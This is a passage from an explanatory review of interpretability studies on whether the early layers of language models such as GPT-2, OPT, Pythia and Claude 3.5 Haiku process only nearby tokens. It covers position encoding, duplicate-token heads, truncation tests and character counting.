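| ALiBi (score in every layer) | BLOOM | $q_i^\top k_j - c\,(i-j)$ |
| None (score in every layer) | experimental models | $q_i^\top k_j$ |

Here $e$ and $p$ are the token and position vectors, $W$ combines a head's query and key weights, $R$ is a rotation, and $c$ is a constant that differs between heads. The table leaves out normalisation and biases.

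In GPT-2, position is part of the vectors that enter Layer 0. A head in Layer 10 can use this information only if it can still separate it from everything the previous ten layers have added to the residual stream. RoPE, which Llama 2 uses, applies its rotation when computing attention scores in every layer, so Layer 10 has the same direct access to the distance between two tokens as Layer 0. No early layer has to encode position for the later ones. The common account is therefore wrong about where position is encoded in both designs.

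The formula describes what RoPE makes available, which may differ from what a trained model does with it. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as copying and addition, then tested them on inputs longer than those in training. The RoPE models did about as badly on the longer inputs as models with absolute position codes, and worse than models with other relative codes.

### What GPT-2's first attention layer looks for

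The brackets in the first row of the table expand into separate products of tokens and positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked this out for all 12 heads in Layer 0 of GPT-2 small, with normalisation and biases included. They needed no text and no run of the model, because everything in the formula comes from the weights. The full score has six terms:

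$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In the first fraction, $e_i^\top W e_j$ compares the two tokens, $p_i^\top W p_j$ compares the two positions, and the other two products compare a token with a position. The second fraction comes from the query bias and doesn't depend on the attending token. It adds a fixed term to each earlier token's attention score for its identity, $b^\top e_j$, and another for its position, $b^\top p_j$. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides the vector.

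The token comparison term gives higher scores to related tokens. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary items by this term. In head 7, the top two were " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head ranked " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest, so it links parts of names as well as parts of words.

To compare the heads, the researchers measured how well the token comparison picks out the tokens that most often come before the current one in OpenWebText. Averaged over all current tokens, the AUROC was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.81 for head 11, where 0.5 is chance. But frequent pairs also include ordinary neighbours such as "of the", so the score shows that a head favours tokens that usually come before the current one, which is less specific than favouring the missing piece of a word.

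Head 1 scored only 0.40 because its token comparison is largest when the two tokens are identical, and the same token rarely appears twice in a row. This fits its known role as a duplicate-token head.

Two terms favour nearby tokens. The position bonus, $b^\top p_j$, rises steadily with $j$. Since GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, the most recent ones always get the highest bonus. This resembles ALiBi, except that GPT-2 learned the preference in training. The comparison of positions, $p_i^\top W p_j$, rises and falls in waves as $j$ changes, but it is also high near the current token. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the waves almost vanished and the attention fell mostly on nearby tokens.

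The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding two terms multiplies their effects on the attention weight. " Sap" just before "iens" gets a boost for being related and another for being close, while the same token 200 places earlier gets only the first. Combinations of a token with a position contribute very little to this calculation. When the researchers removed each term in turn, removing the two mixed terms changed the attention weights least. The fixed bonus for what a token is mattered a good deal. In head 7 it has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention.

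At position 500 in OpenWebText passages, head 7's average attention closely followed the curve that the two position terms predict. Head 1 departed from its curve because its token comparison scores, which range from −47 to 127, outweigh its position scores, which span only about 40 points.

The vector for the first position has a much higher variance than the others, so LayerNorm divides its score by a larger number. Because the score is negative, this brings it closer to zero and raises the attention that the first token gets. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 uses the first token as an "attention sink", a token that receives attention when no other token is useful to attend to. In longer texts, the growing bonus for recent positions can outweigh this effect.

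Layer 0 of GPT-2 therefore uses position to select which tokens to read. The head's output mostly carries information from those tokens, including the identity of the neighbouring token. This is further evidence against the token-only version for GPT-2 small, but it fits the local version well, since the heads attend more to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word or name.

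Attention scores don't measure how much later layers use the information these heads move. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, larger GPT-2 models didn't finish joining two pieces until Layer 7, so a suitable attention pattern in Layer 0 is only a first step. Kamoda and colleagues also say that something should switch the mechanism off for words that are already a single token, since they have no missing pieces to find, but that they haven't found this switch in the weights.

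The analysis also doesn't carry over to newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Their linear layers have no biases, so the two fixed bonuses disappear from the formula, and they use RoPE, so there are no position vectors to separate out. These models may still attend more to nearby tokens, but they have to do so through a different mechanism.

### Neurons that respond to position in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that some MLP neurons in Meta's OPT models fire at certain positions regardless of the text, as the common account describes. These models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, use learned position vectors.

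In OPT's MLPs a neuron is either active or exactly zero, so the researchers could record how often each one was active at each of 2,048 positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They measured how much a neuron's activity reveals about position by the mutual information,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

where $f_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$ and $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions. They called a neuron positional if the value was above 0.05. That is a low bar, because a neuron that is active at exactly half of the positions, the same ones in every text, would score 0.69 in natural units. Many of the neurons that passed were far more regular than the bar required.

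The clearest case is in Layer 1 of the smallest model, where ten neurons each respond to a different set of position ranges. Their patterns are nearly the same apart from a shift, and all ten are needed to cover every position in the text.

These ten neurons add no information about position, since the input vector already identified it exactly. Like a bigram guess, they put information from the input into a form that is easier to use. A later layer can get the range "between 200 and 300" from one active neuron, but that range might be hard to separate from the others in the raw vector. For these neurons, the strict version is right about what an early layer encodes.

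Later layers also encode position. In most OPT models, positional neurons come in two waves, one in roughly the first third of the network and another in the rest. Voita and colleagues suggest that the first wave helps detect short patterns and the second helps with longer contexts, but they haven't tested this.

Neurons with the repeating pattern were the most common type of positional neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on absolute position. But their method looks at one neuron at a time, so it would miss a position that a large model represents across many neurons together. The larger models also receive the same kind of exact position vectors at the input, so at most, single neurons mark position less explicitly as models grow.

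The early half of these networks also contains many neurons that respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, regardless of context. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of them. More than 80% of such neurons write a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which lowers those tokens' scores. The tokens whose scores rise most are often plausible next tokens. In the largest model, for example, one such neuron detects "title" and promotes "holder". This supports the token-only version for these neurons but counts against the strict one, because merely recording a token would not require pushing the state away from it.

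### Models without a position code

The last row of the table describes a model with no position vectors or rotations. If attention could reach the whole input, it would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. But in a GPT-style model the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the first token can attend to one position and the hundredth to a hundred. If a layer can compute how many tokens a given token can attend to, that number gives the token's position.

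Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that Layer 0 alone can do this. In their construction, every token has the same key, so one head spreads its attention evenly and gives each of the $t$ tokens it can see a weight of $1/t$. The value vector contains a 1 for the marker at the start of the text and a 0 for everything else. The head therefore outputs

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{1}{t}\, v_j = \frac{1}{t}$$

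and the Layer 0 MLP can convert this into the position $t$. At the fourth token, for example, the head outputs 0.25. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Something similar happens even without training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, took a GPT-style model with random weights and no position code, and fed it random vectors in place of words. With random weights, attention is spread almost evenly, so each output is close to an average of everything up to that point. The more independent vectors go into an average, the smaller it tends to be. Chi and colleagues calculate that, at position $m$, the variance of each entry in the attention output is

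$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the spread of the random weights. With their settings ($d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$), this is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.00019 at the five-hundredth.

They then trained a small classifier to read positions from these random models. It did better than always guessing the middle of the 512-token sequence, and it improved as they added layers. In a model like BERT, which has no causal mask, the variance would be the same at every position, so it could not be used to tell positions apart.

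*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the effect to another property, the similarity of nearby embeddings. The causal mask should produce this similarity, because positions 100 and 101 average almost the same tokens, while positions 10 and 100 share far fewer. The two explanations are compatible, since an average over a growing set of tokens changes in both size and direction.

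In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained full-sized language models to see whether this matters in practice. Their main model had 24 layers, 1.3 billion parameters and no position code, and they compared it with models of the same design that had one. They report perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better.

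| Position code | GPT-style model, 1.3 billion parameters | BERT-style model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned absolute | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal (fixed absolute) | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the position code barely affects the GPT-style model, but the BERT-style model fails without one. Both results are expected if the causal mask supplies the position. The two columns aren't comparable, because a BERT-style model fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides.

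To find in which layer the position appears, Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer to predict a token's place among 1,024. In the model without position codes, the probe after Layer 0 did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could estimate the position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as those on the model with learned position vectors. They were more accurate near the beginning of a text, which fits the variance formula, since the variance differs by about 10% between the ninth and tenth positions but by 0.2% between the 500th and 501st.

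Layer 0 of a random model already depends on position, yet a probe on Layer 0 of a trained model does not detect this. Chi and colleagues found that the expected decline in variance is still present in Layer 0 of a trained model of this kind. They think the differences there are too small for a classifier to learn from easily. If so, the state after Layer 0 depends on position, but the next few layers have to amplify the signal before a probe can read it.

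The trained model also used the order of its input. Haviv and colleagues picked one token at random in each text and shuffled everything before it, and the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. Shuffling also breaks up words and phrases, so the result shows that the model depends on word order in general, but not that it needs the absolute position the probe recovered.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found signs that models without position codes rely more on the distance between tokens than on absolute position. They compared attention patterns in small models trained with and without position codes. The patterns in models without codes were most similar to those in models with T5's relative code, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance, and least similar to those in models with absolute codes or RoPE. But for each pair of models they compared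 only the two most similar heads in each layer, so the other heads may behave quite differently. The finding is compatible with the probes, because a later head can calculate the distance between two tokens once their states contain their absolute positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for this calculation too.

Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without a position code, and it also developed positional neurons. These neurons respond to positions before or after some point. The model had no repeating neurons, which together identify a position quite accurately. This may be partly because it wasn't trained for long enough, since even with position vectors the repeating neurons appeared only somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches.

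These models also fit poorly with the local version of the claim. In the trained model that Chi and colleagues examined, Layer 0 attention, averaged over heads, was still spread almost evenly across up to 512 tokens. An average can hide individual heads that focus on the previous token, but the layer as a whole clearly draws on distant text as well as a few neighbouring tokens. Each distant token contributes very little, though, and the layer may use the sum only to estimate how many tokens there are.

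RoPE models have the same causal mask, so they could derive absolute position the same way while getting relative distance from the rotation. Haviv and colleagues could also read positions from their ALiBi model, though less accurately than from the model with no position code, which suggests that a relative code doesn't prevent a model from deriving absolute position. None of these studies probed a RoPE model for absolute position.

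### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A position code can supply a token's place in the text, but not the number of *characters* since the last line break, because tokens differ in length and the count restarts on every line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this number in its early layers.

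The model needs the count to continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space, so the model should predict a line break first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

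The researchers replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. A linear probe on the residual stream after Layer 1 (in the paper's own numbering) predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A second probe, which chose among all 150 possible counts, had a typical error of 5 characters after the same layer, about the length of a short word, so the count at this stage is good but not exact.

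This accuracy is only possible if the state reflects the last line break and the lengths of all the tokens since then. The current token can't account for it because the same word can fall anywhere in a line, and the token's position in the document can't either because the lines vary in width.

The trick for counting positions can in principle also add up token lengths, even though an attention head outputs a weighted average, which doesn't grow with the number of tokens. Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly over the last line break and the $n$ tokens since, and that these $n+1$ tokens contain $C$ characters in total. The line break's share of the attention is $1/(n+1)$, and the average length that the head outputs is $C/(n+1)$. Dividing the average length by the line break's share gives $C$.

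The arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more elaborate. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model uses many attention heads to add up the lengths of tokens. Each head contributes part of the result, because no single head's output varies enough to represent the whole range of counts.

The researchers averaged the Layer 2 states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in only six dimensions. A linear probe can still read the count as a single number on a straight scale. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much of the residual stream.

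Ten features also describe the curve. These features are directions in the model's activations, found by an automatic method that was given no information about line breaks. Each is active over a range of character counts, for example from 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The features resemble the ten neurons that divide up the positions in the smallest OPT model, except that OPT receives its positions with the input, while Claude has to compute the character count.

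Two interventions tested whether the model uses the count. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that carry the count from one early layer, and removed random directions as a comparison. Removing the count directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. The small effect elsewhere makes it unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the model.

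The second intervention changed the count without removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count of 42 with the average for some other count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and set the earlier token's count slightly lower to match. Changing the count altered whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six dimensions that contain the curve. Later computation therefore uses the count in these states.

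The next steps happen in later layers. The model also uses token lengths to estimate the line width from previous lines. Some attention heads then rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the character count and the line width differ by a particular amount. Several heads with different offsets together give an estimate of the characters remaining, which the model compares with the length of the word it is about to write. The researchers could also disrupt this process with particular character sequences that draw these heads' attention to the wrong place, an effect they compare to visual illusions.

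Character counting is stronger evidence against the common account than the joining of word pieces, because it makes a state depend on more of the text. A line of 150 characters contains roughly thirty tokens of English, and a state near its end depends on where the line began and on the length of every token since. This dependence extends beyond a few neighbours and is unrelated to rebuilding a word or a name, so all three versions of the claim fail for the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strict version could be kept by counting characters as a kind of position, but it would then allow early layers to compute a new quantity from dozens of tokens, which is the sort of processing it was meant to rule out.

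The reply has some merit as a description of *what* information crosses such distances. The experiments show that early layers collect the lengths of distant tokens, but not whether they also collect anything about the tokens' meaning.

The finding may also help explain why the J-lens gave only noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lens that ranks words can easily miss a number between 1 and 150 that matters only for line breaks, even though that number can be one of the clearest signals in the state to someone looking for it. This connection is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two studies examined different Claude models.

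Researchers have begun to look for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal write-up, reports features that are most active in the middle of a range of positions and fade on either side, much like those in Claude. T-Tech also found that larger models weren't always better at predicting line breaks.

Counting characters seems to be common among language models, but the neat curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be only one way to do it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to the states at layer 5 of a language model, for counts from 20 to 300, and the fit was poor ($R^2$ = 0.18). Removing the directions of the helix increased line-breaking errors mainly for wider lines.

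## Cutting the prompt short: how much distant context reaches the first layers

The early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku draw on some thirty tokens of text to count the characters in a long line. But the character count is only one signal, so it doesn't show how much distant text affects early states in general. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tested this on passages from the Pile by deleting the distant text and measuring how much the states changed. They describe the test in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

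While studying how a model recalls facts about athletes, they had noticed that the text before a name hardly changed the model's state at the end of the name. They suspected that something similar holds for every token, with the first 10 to 20% of layers specialising in nearby tokens and text more than about ten tokens back coming in only after that. If so, the first layers wouldn't even detect which language a text is in. They reasoned that a fragment of a long word means little by itself, so a model may gain little from relating it to distant text before it has put the word together.

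This is close to the local version of the claim, with a somewhat wider limit.

### Comparing the full run with the cut one

The experimenter picks a token in a passage and runs the model on the whole passage, then again on only the last 1, 5 or 10 tokens up to and including that token. If early layers ignore distant text, the token's residual stream should be almost identical in the two runs at early layers and diverge later. The plots show 32 layers, the same number as in Pythia 2.8B, which the rest of the series studies.

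Pythia is convenient here because it uses RoPE, which encodes position through the distances between tokens, and a cut doesn't change those distances for the tokens that remain. In GPT-2, the same cut would normally give each remaining token a different position vector, which would change the states even if the removed context had no effect.

Nanda and colleagues compared the streams by cosine similarity after subtracting the mean. If $h_\ell$ is the stream from the full run, $h_\ell^{(k)}$ the one from the run with $k$ tokens, and $\mu_\ell$ the average stream over all tokens at that layer, the measure is

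$$\text{sim}_\ell(k) = \cos\big(h_\ell - \mu_\ell,\; h_\ell^{(k)} - \mu_\ell\big)$$

They subtract the mean because all residual streams have a large component in common. If the squared length of this common part were three times that of the part that varies, two unrelated tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 3/4. The states before and after cutting the prompt would then look similar even if the cut had changed everything of interest.

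Squaring the cosine gives the share of squared length that the two states have in common, so a cosine of 0.9 means they share about 81%. If a state held 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, about 81 of them would be the same in both runs. But real signals differ in size. A signal that makes up little of the vector's length barely affects the cosine, even if later layers depend on it heavily. The few dimensions with enormous variance that Belrose and colleagues found could also dominate the cosine.

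### What the cut changes

With five tokens kept, the median similarity is much higher in early layers than in later ones, but it is already below 1 at Layer 0. Even with ten tokens, it usually isn't close to 1. The similarity falls gradually between Layer 0 and Layer 10 and then roughly levels off. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early layers specialise in local processing "softly", so some distant information reaches them too.

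The similarity rises again in the final layer. The researchers guess that a state normally serves two purposes, predicting the next token and passing information to later positions, and that the next token depends mostly on nearby words. They were surprised that the rise comes only in the last layer, since they expected the last several layers to concentrate on the next token. The transformer's design may explain part of this. Attention in the last layer can read the streams that enter it, but no attention reads the streams that leave it, so the last layer is the only one where the model can discard information meant for other positions without hurting its predictions.

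The nearest few tokens already affect the state considerably just after Layer 0. Nanda and colleagues show this with the run that keeps only the current token and a start marker. Even at that point, its similarity to the full run is much lower than that of the five-token run. The five-token run's high early similarity is therefore not simply due to the token embedding still dominating the stream, which would make almost any cut look harmless.

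In Pythia, this difference must come from attention, because the Layer 0 MLP receives no context. It also contradicts Lad and colleagues, who studied Pythia 2.8B among other models and inferred from deleting layers that the first layer depends only on the current token.

Cutting the prompt removes the content of earlier tokens, but it also affects the current token in two other ways. Attention weights must add up to one, so when the distant tokens disappear, their share of the attention goes to the remaining ones. That changes a head's output even if the distant tokens contributed nothing useful. The cut also reduces the number of tokens the current one can attend to under the causal mask, and a model can work out absolute position from that number. Both effects lower the similarity and make early layers look less local than they are. Replacing the distant text with unrelated text of the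 same length would avoid most of this problem.

### Do the curves show specialisation?

A reader of the post objected that the curves for five and ten tokens move almost in step. All the curves start to fall together, and the single-token curve falls further, which shows that close context matters more but not that the model processes it first. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short-range, typically within the same sentence, and that the claim is that early layers make less use of text a hundred tokens back. The reader then asked why the plot did not include longer cuts, and pointed out that most of the fall in the ten-token curve happens in the early layers. This appears to mean that the model also does much of its reading beyond ten tokens in those layers.

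A simple calculation supports the reader. Imagine a network in which every layer is equally local. The embedding has squared length $E$, and each layer adds an independent update of squared length $u$, of which a fixed share $f$ depends on the deleted text. After $n$ layers, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}_n = 1 - f\,\frac{nu}{E + nu}$$

With $E = 2u$ and $f = 0.5$, this gives 0.83 after one layer, 0.58 after ten and 0.53 after 32. The curve falls through the early layers and then flattens, much like the observed one, even though no layer in this calculation specialises. The comparison with the one-token run doesn't rule out a lack of specialisation in the real network, because a network that prefers nearby tokens at every depth would show the same gap. Finding specialisation would require comparing what each layer *adds* in the two runs, since the stream accumulates everything from the layers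 before.

The test is better at measuring dependence. It shows that some text more than ten tokens back affects the residual stream in the early layers of Pythia 2.8B, and that the nearest tokens affect it more. Whether the relative influence of near and distant tokens changes with depth is a separate question.

### Which tokens change most

The median does not reflect the long tail of tokens whose states change a lot. Nanda and colleagues sorted the tokens by type and found large differences between types already after Layer 0, with ten tokens kept. Alphabetic tokens, including word fragments but excluding very common words, had extremely high similarity. Similarity was notably lower for common words such as "the" and "which", and lower still for punctuation.

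They suggest several reasons. The model must combine a word fragment with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, whereas a comma or "the" has a clear meaning at once, so long-range processing can start earlier there. Pronouns may gather information about the person or thing they refer to. Other research has found that models summarise the sentiment of a clause at commas, and a clause may be longer than ten tokens. Another possible reason is an artefact of the method. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a "resting position", or attention sink, and give it a state of very large norm. Cutting the prompt can leave a full stop from the middle of a passage near the start, where it may become an attention sink.

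The evidence for common words is partly circular, because the researchers built their list of 23 by repeatedly looking for tokens with unusually low similarity. The list is still informative because almost all the words on it are grammatical. Subtracting the mean may also lower the similarity of common words. Frequent tokens weigh heavily in the mean, so their states may lie closer to it, and subtracting it would then leave a shorter vector. The same amount of context would rotate that shorter vector more.

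### Attention by distance

The reader who objected to the curves also proposed a more direct check, measuring how far back heads attend in each layer. For each layer, Lad and colleagues averaged, over heads and tokens, the share of attention that goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and the preference weakened with depth. This is better evidence for specialisation than the truncation curves because it compares layers with one another.

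Still, the share of attention on nearby tokens could fall in deeper layers even if those layers don't use more distant text. Many heads use the first token as an attention sink. According to an informal report on GPT-2 XL, this pattern is strong in most of the network but absent from a block of about eight early layers and from the last few. A middle layer that puts half of its attention on the first token will have a low share for nearby tokens even if all the content it uses is nearby. One would have to exclude the first token to tell whether deeper layers use more distant text.

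Intervention experiments also show much of the transfer happening after the early layers. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* uses causal tracing to follow information from early tokens of a prompt to its last token. The transfer centred on roughly layers 10 to 15 when the model recited memorised text, and on about layer 30 when it completed a fact about a subject. These traces follow only the information that determines the answer, so they could easily miss smaller transfers in the first layers.

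An average over heads can likewise hide one head that behaves quite differently from the rest. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying it would be surprising if early layers did no long-range processing, because GPT-2 small is known to have a duplicate-token head in Layer 0.

### A repeated name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified that head in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference of 3.56.

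To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only a chosen later component and held all other heads at their original values. They started from the answer and worked backwards. Heads in Layers 9 and 10 attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy the name. Heads in Layers 7 and 8 stop those later heads from attending to "John". The Layer 7 and 8 heads read from the second "John", where earlier heads have written a signal that the name is a repeat.

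Part of that signal comes from duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The two clearest examples are head 1 in Layer 0 and head 0 in Layer 3. Head 10 in Layer 0 does something similar, but less cleanly.

The researchers also measured how much the task depends on each of these heads. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside their proposed 26-head circuit with averages, then did the same to duplicate-token heads.

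| Duplicate-token heads kept in the circuit | Preference for the right name (logits) |
|---|---|
| All three | about 3.1 |
| Only Layer 0, head 1 | 1.90 |
| Only Layer 0, head 10 | 1.66 |
| Only Layer 3, head 0 | 1.05 |
| None | 0.60 |

A preference of 3.1 makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", and one of 0.60 makes it less than twice as probable. Each of the two heads in Layer 0 restores more than the one in Layer 3. These figures apply to the stripped-down circuit. Wang and colleagues found that other heads can take over when some are missing, so the full model may lose less.

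In the example, the first "John" is six tokens before the second, and in the longest of the sentence templates the distance is eleven, which might still count as local. The researchers also tested a longer distance by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that each token's earlier copy was exactly 100 places back. Head 1 in layer 0 and head 0 in layer 3 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy. Random tokens have no grammar and form no words, so only the match between the two copies can explain this attention.

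This contradicts the local version of the claim for GPT-2 small. "John" is already a complete name, so the head isn't rebuilding a word from its pieces, and it attends to the earlier "John" rather than to several nearer tokens. Part of the state at the second "John" therefore depends on whether the name occurred before. If the prompt started just after the first "John", that part would change in the first layer.

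It also shows a gap in the reasoning behind the DeepMind hypothesis. Messy tokens are a reason to delay long-range processing only if that processing needs whole words. A head can detect a repeated token from the two token embeddings alone, which are available before any layer runs. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights to confirm that the head works by comparing tokens, but Kamoda and colleagues later analyzed the weights and found that its token comparison is largest for identical tokens.

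The duplicate-token heads seem to contribute mostly a pointer to the earlier copy. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where the names had traded places, performance dropped almost as much as when they patched the heads in Layers 7 and 8 in the same way. Performance hardly changed when they used different names in the same places. The researchers patched the duplicate-token heads together with some heads in Layers 5 and 6, so the experiment doesn't isolate Layer 0. The pointer gives the position of another token, and the model can compute it only by comparing the two tokens, though a defender of the strict version could say that it is still a kind of position.

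### Heads that attend one token back

The same study found two previous-token heads, head 2 in Layer 2 and head 11 in Layer 4. On random text, they attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. In the sentence about Mary and John, they store at "went" the information that the previous token was "John". When "John" appears again, induction heads in Layers 5 and 6 use this information to find the token after the first "John". In ordinary text, they can then predict that the same continuation will follow.

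Without these two heads, the circuit's preference for the right name fell from about 3.1 to 1.31. The heads attend only one token back, which fits the local version. Their purpose doesn't fit it, because rather than join fragments, they label each token with its predecessor so that later heads can find repeated sequences anywhere in the text.

The order of the layers also doesn't fit neatly with a simple progression from near to far context. In GPT-2 small, a head that can find a copy 100 tokens back is in Layer 0, while the most consistent previous-token heads are in Layers 2 and 4.

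### Layer 0 as a summary of the text

A duplicate-token head responds to one particular earlier token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes a more diffuse use of distant text in the same layer. Six of the 12 heads in Layer 0 of GPT-2 small spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. For these heads, the attention from a given token to position $i$ is approximately

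$$A_i \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i \cdot \text{content}(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \cdot \text{content}(x_j)}$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight that the head would give the position if all tokens were identical, and $\text{content}(x_i)$ adjusts it for the token there. Because the denominator adds up many small terms, it stays fairly constant within a text and, for the most part, from one text to another. Gibson therefore estimated it once, from a single sample text. Each token in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution $c(x_i)$ to a given neuron in the Layer 0 MLP, and the six heads together supply that neuron with

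$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c(x_i)$$

This is a weighted count of words. The weights can be used to find which tokens raise or lower a neuron's activation, without running the model on a large corpus. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "UK" raise the activation of neuron 704, and "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. This neuron had not been active on the sample text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

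Gibson checked the formula against the six heads' actual contributions on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText. For the median neuron the correlation was 0.95, and the formula left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It works less well on texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of very common words. Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and didn't test whether later layers use these neurons, but the analysis shows that the neurons' input depends on the wider text.

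Detecting a variety of English closely resembles the example Nanda and colleagues gave of what early layers should *not* do. Like finding a repeated name, it works on raw tokens, because counting spellings needs no earlier processing. The results may partly reflect different ideas of "local". Most heads in GPT-2 small's Layer 0 give most of their attention to the last 50 tokens. That is a small part of the model's 1,024-token window, but five times the length of the longest prompt in the truncation test, which has ten tokens.

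One of Gibson's six heads is head 10, the less clean of the duplicate-token heads in Layer 0. Wang and colleagues saw it attend to earlier copies when the current token was a repeated name. This is compatible with Gibson's description, which is based on the head's behaviour on "the".

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the truncation test on a model from 2025 or 2026. In their revised paper of June 2025, Lad and colleagues added Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, both released in 2024, to the models on which they base their account of local attention. Gibson's method doesn't yet extend to models with RoPE, where a head's preference between two tokens can change with their positions. In a preliminary look at Pythia, Gibson couldn't rule out that the same head does different jobs at different positions. The summary neurons and the Layer 0 duplicate-token head are therefore established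 only for GPT-2 small. For current models, the best evidence that early layers use context well beyond a few neighbouring tokens is still the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

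## Word class, word sense and syntax: from probing BERT to tracing grammatical number in Pythia

Layer 0 of GPT-2 small can distinguish Commonwealth from American English by counting spellings. Word class and syntax are harder because they depend on how particular words relate to each other. Two 2019 studies probed BERT layer by layer for this kind of information, and a 2026 study traced one part of it, the difference between singular and plural, through a small Pythia model.

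A word like "run" can show whether a layer uses context, because it is a noun in "the run" and a verb in "they run". Its embedding and position are the same in both phrases, so a probe on $h_0$ predicts the same word class for both and is right about exactly one.

Attention in Layer 0 can change this. If one head gives the previous word a weight of $A$, and we ignore the MLP and the other heads, a linear probe with direction $w$ gives "run" the score

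$$w \cdot h_1 = w\cdot e_{\text{run}} + A\; w\cdot W_O W_V\, e_{\text{previous}}$$

Suppose a positive score means "noun", "run" alone scores −0.5, "the" contributes 3 and "they" contributes −1. With $A = 0.5$, the totals are 1.0 for "the run" and −1.0 for "they run", so the probe classifies "run" correctly in both. This requires only one head that attends to the previous token, and no syntactic analysis. If a probe passes this test, the token-only version of the claim is false for that layer, but the layer may still use only neighbouring words.

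*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a harder pair. In "The city houses ten thousand people", "houses" is a verb, while in "The city houses are smaller than the country houses" its first occurrence is a noun. A GPT-style model has the same state at that word in both sentences, in every layer, because it processes each word without access to later ones. BERT reads in both directions, so its Layer 0 can already use "ten" or "are". BERT may therefore distinguish the verb from the noun in its first layer, while a GPT-style model can't do so at that word in any layer. This limits how far findings about BERT's layers apply to newer models.

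### The order of tasks in BERT

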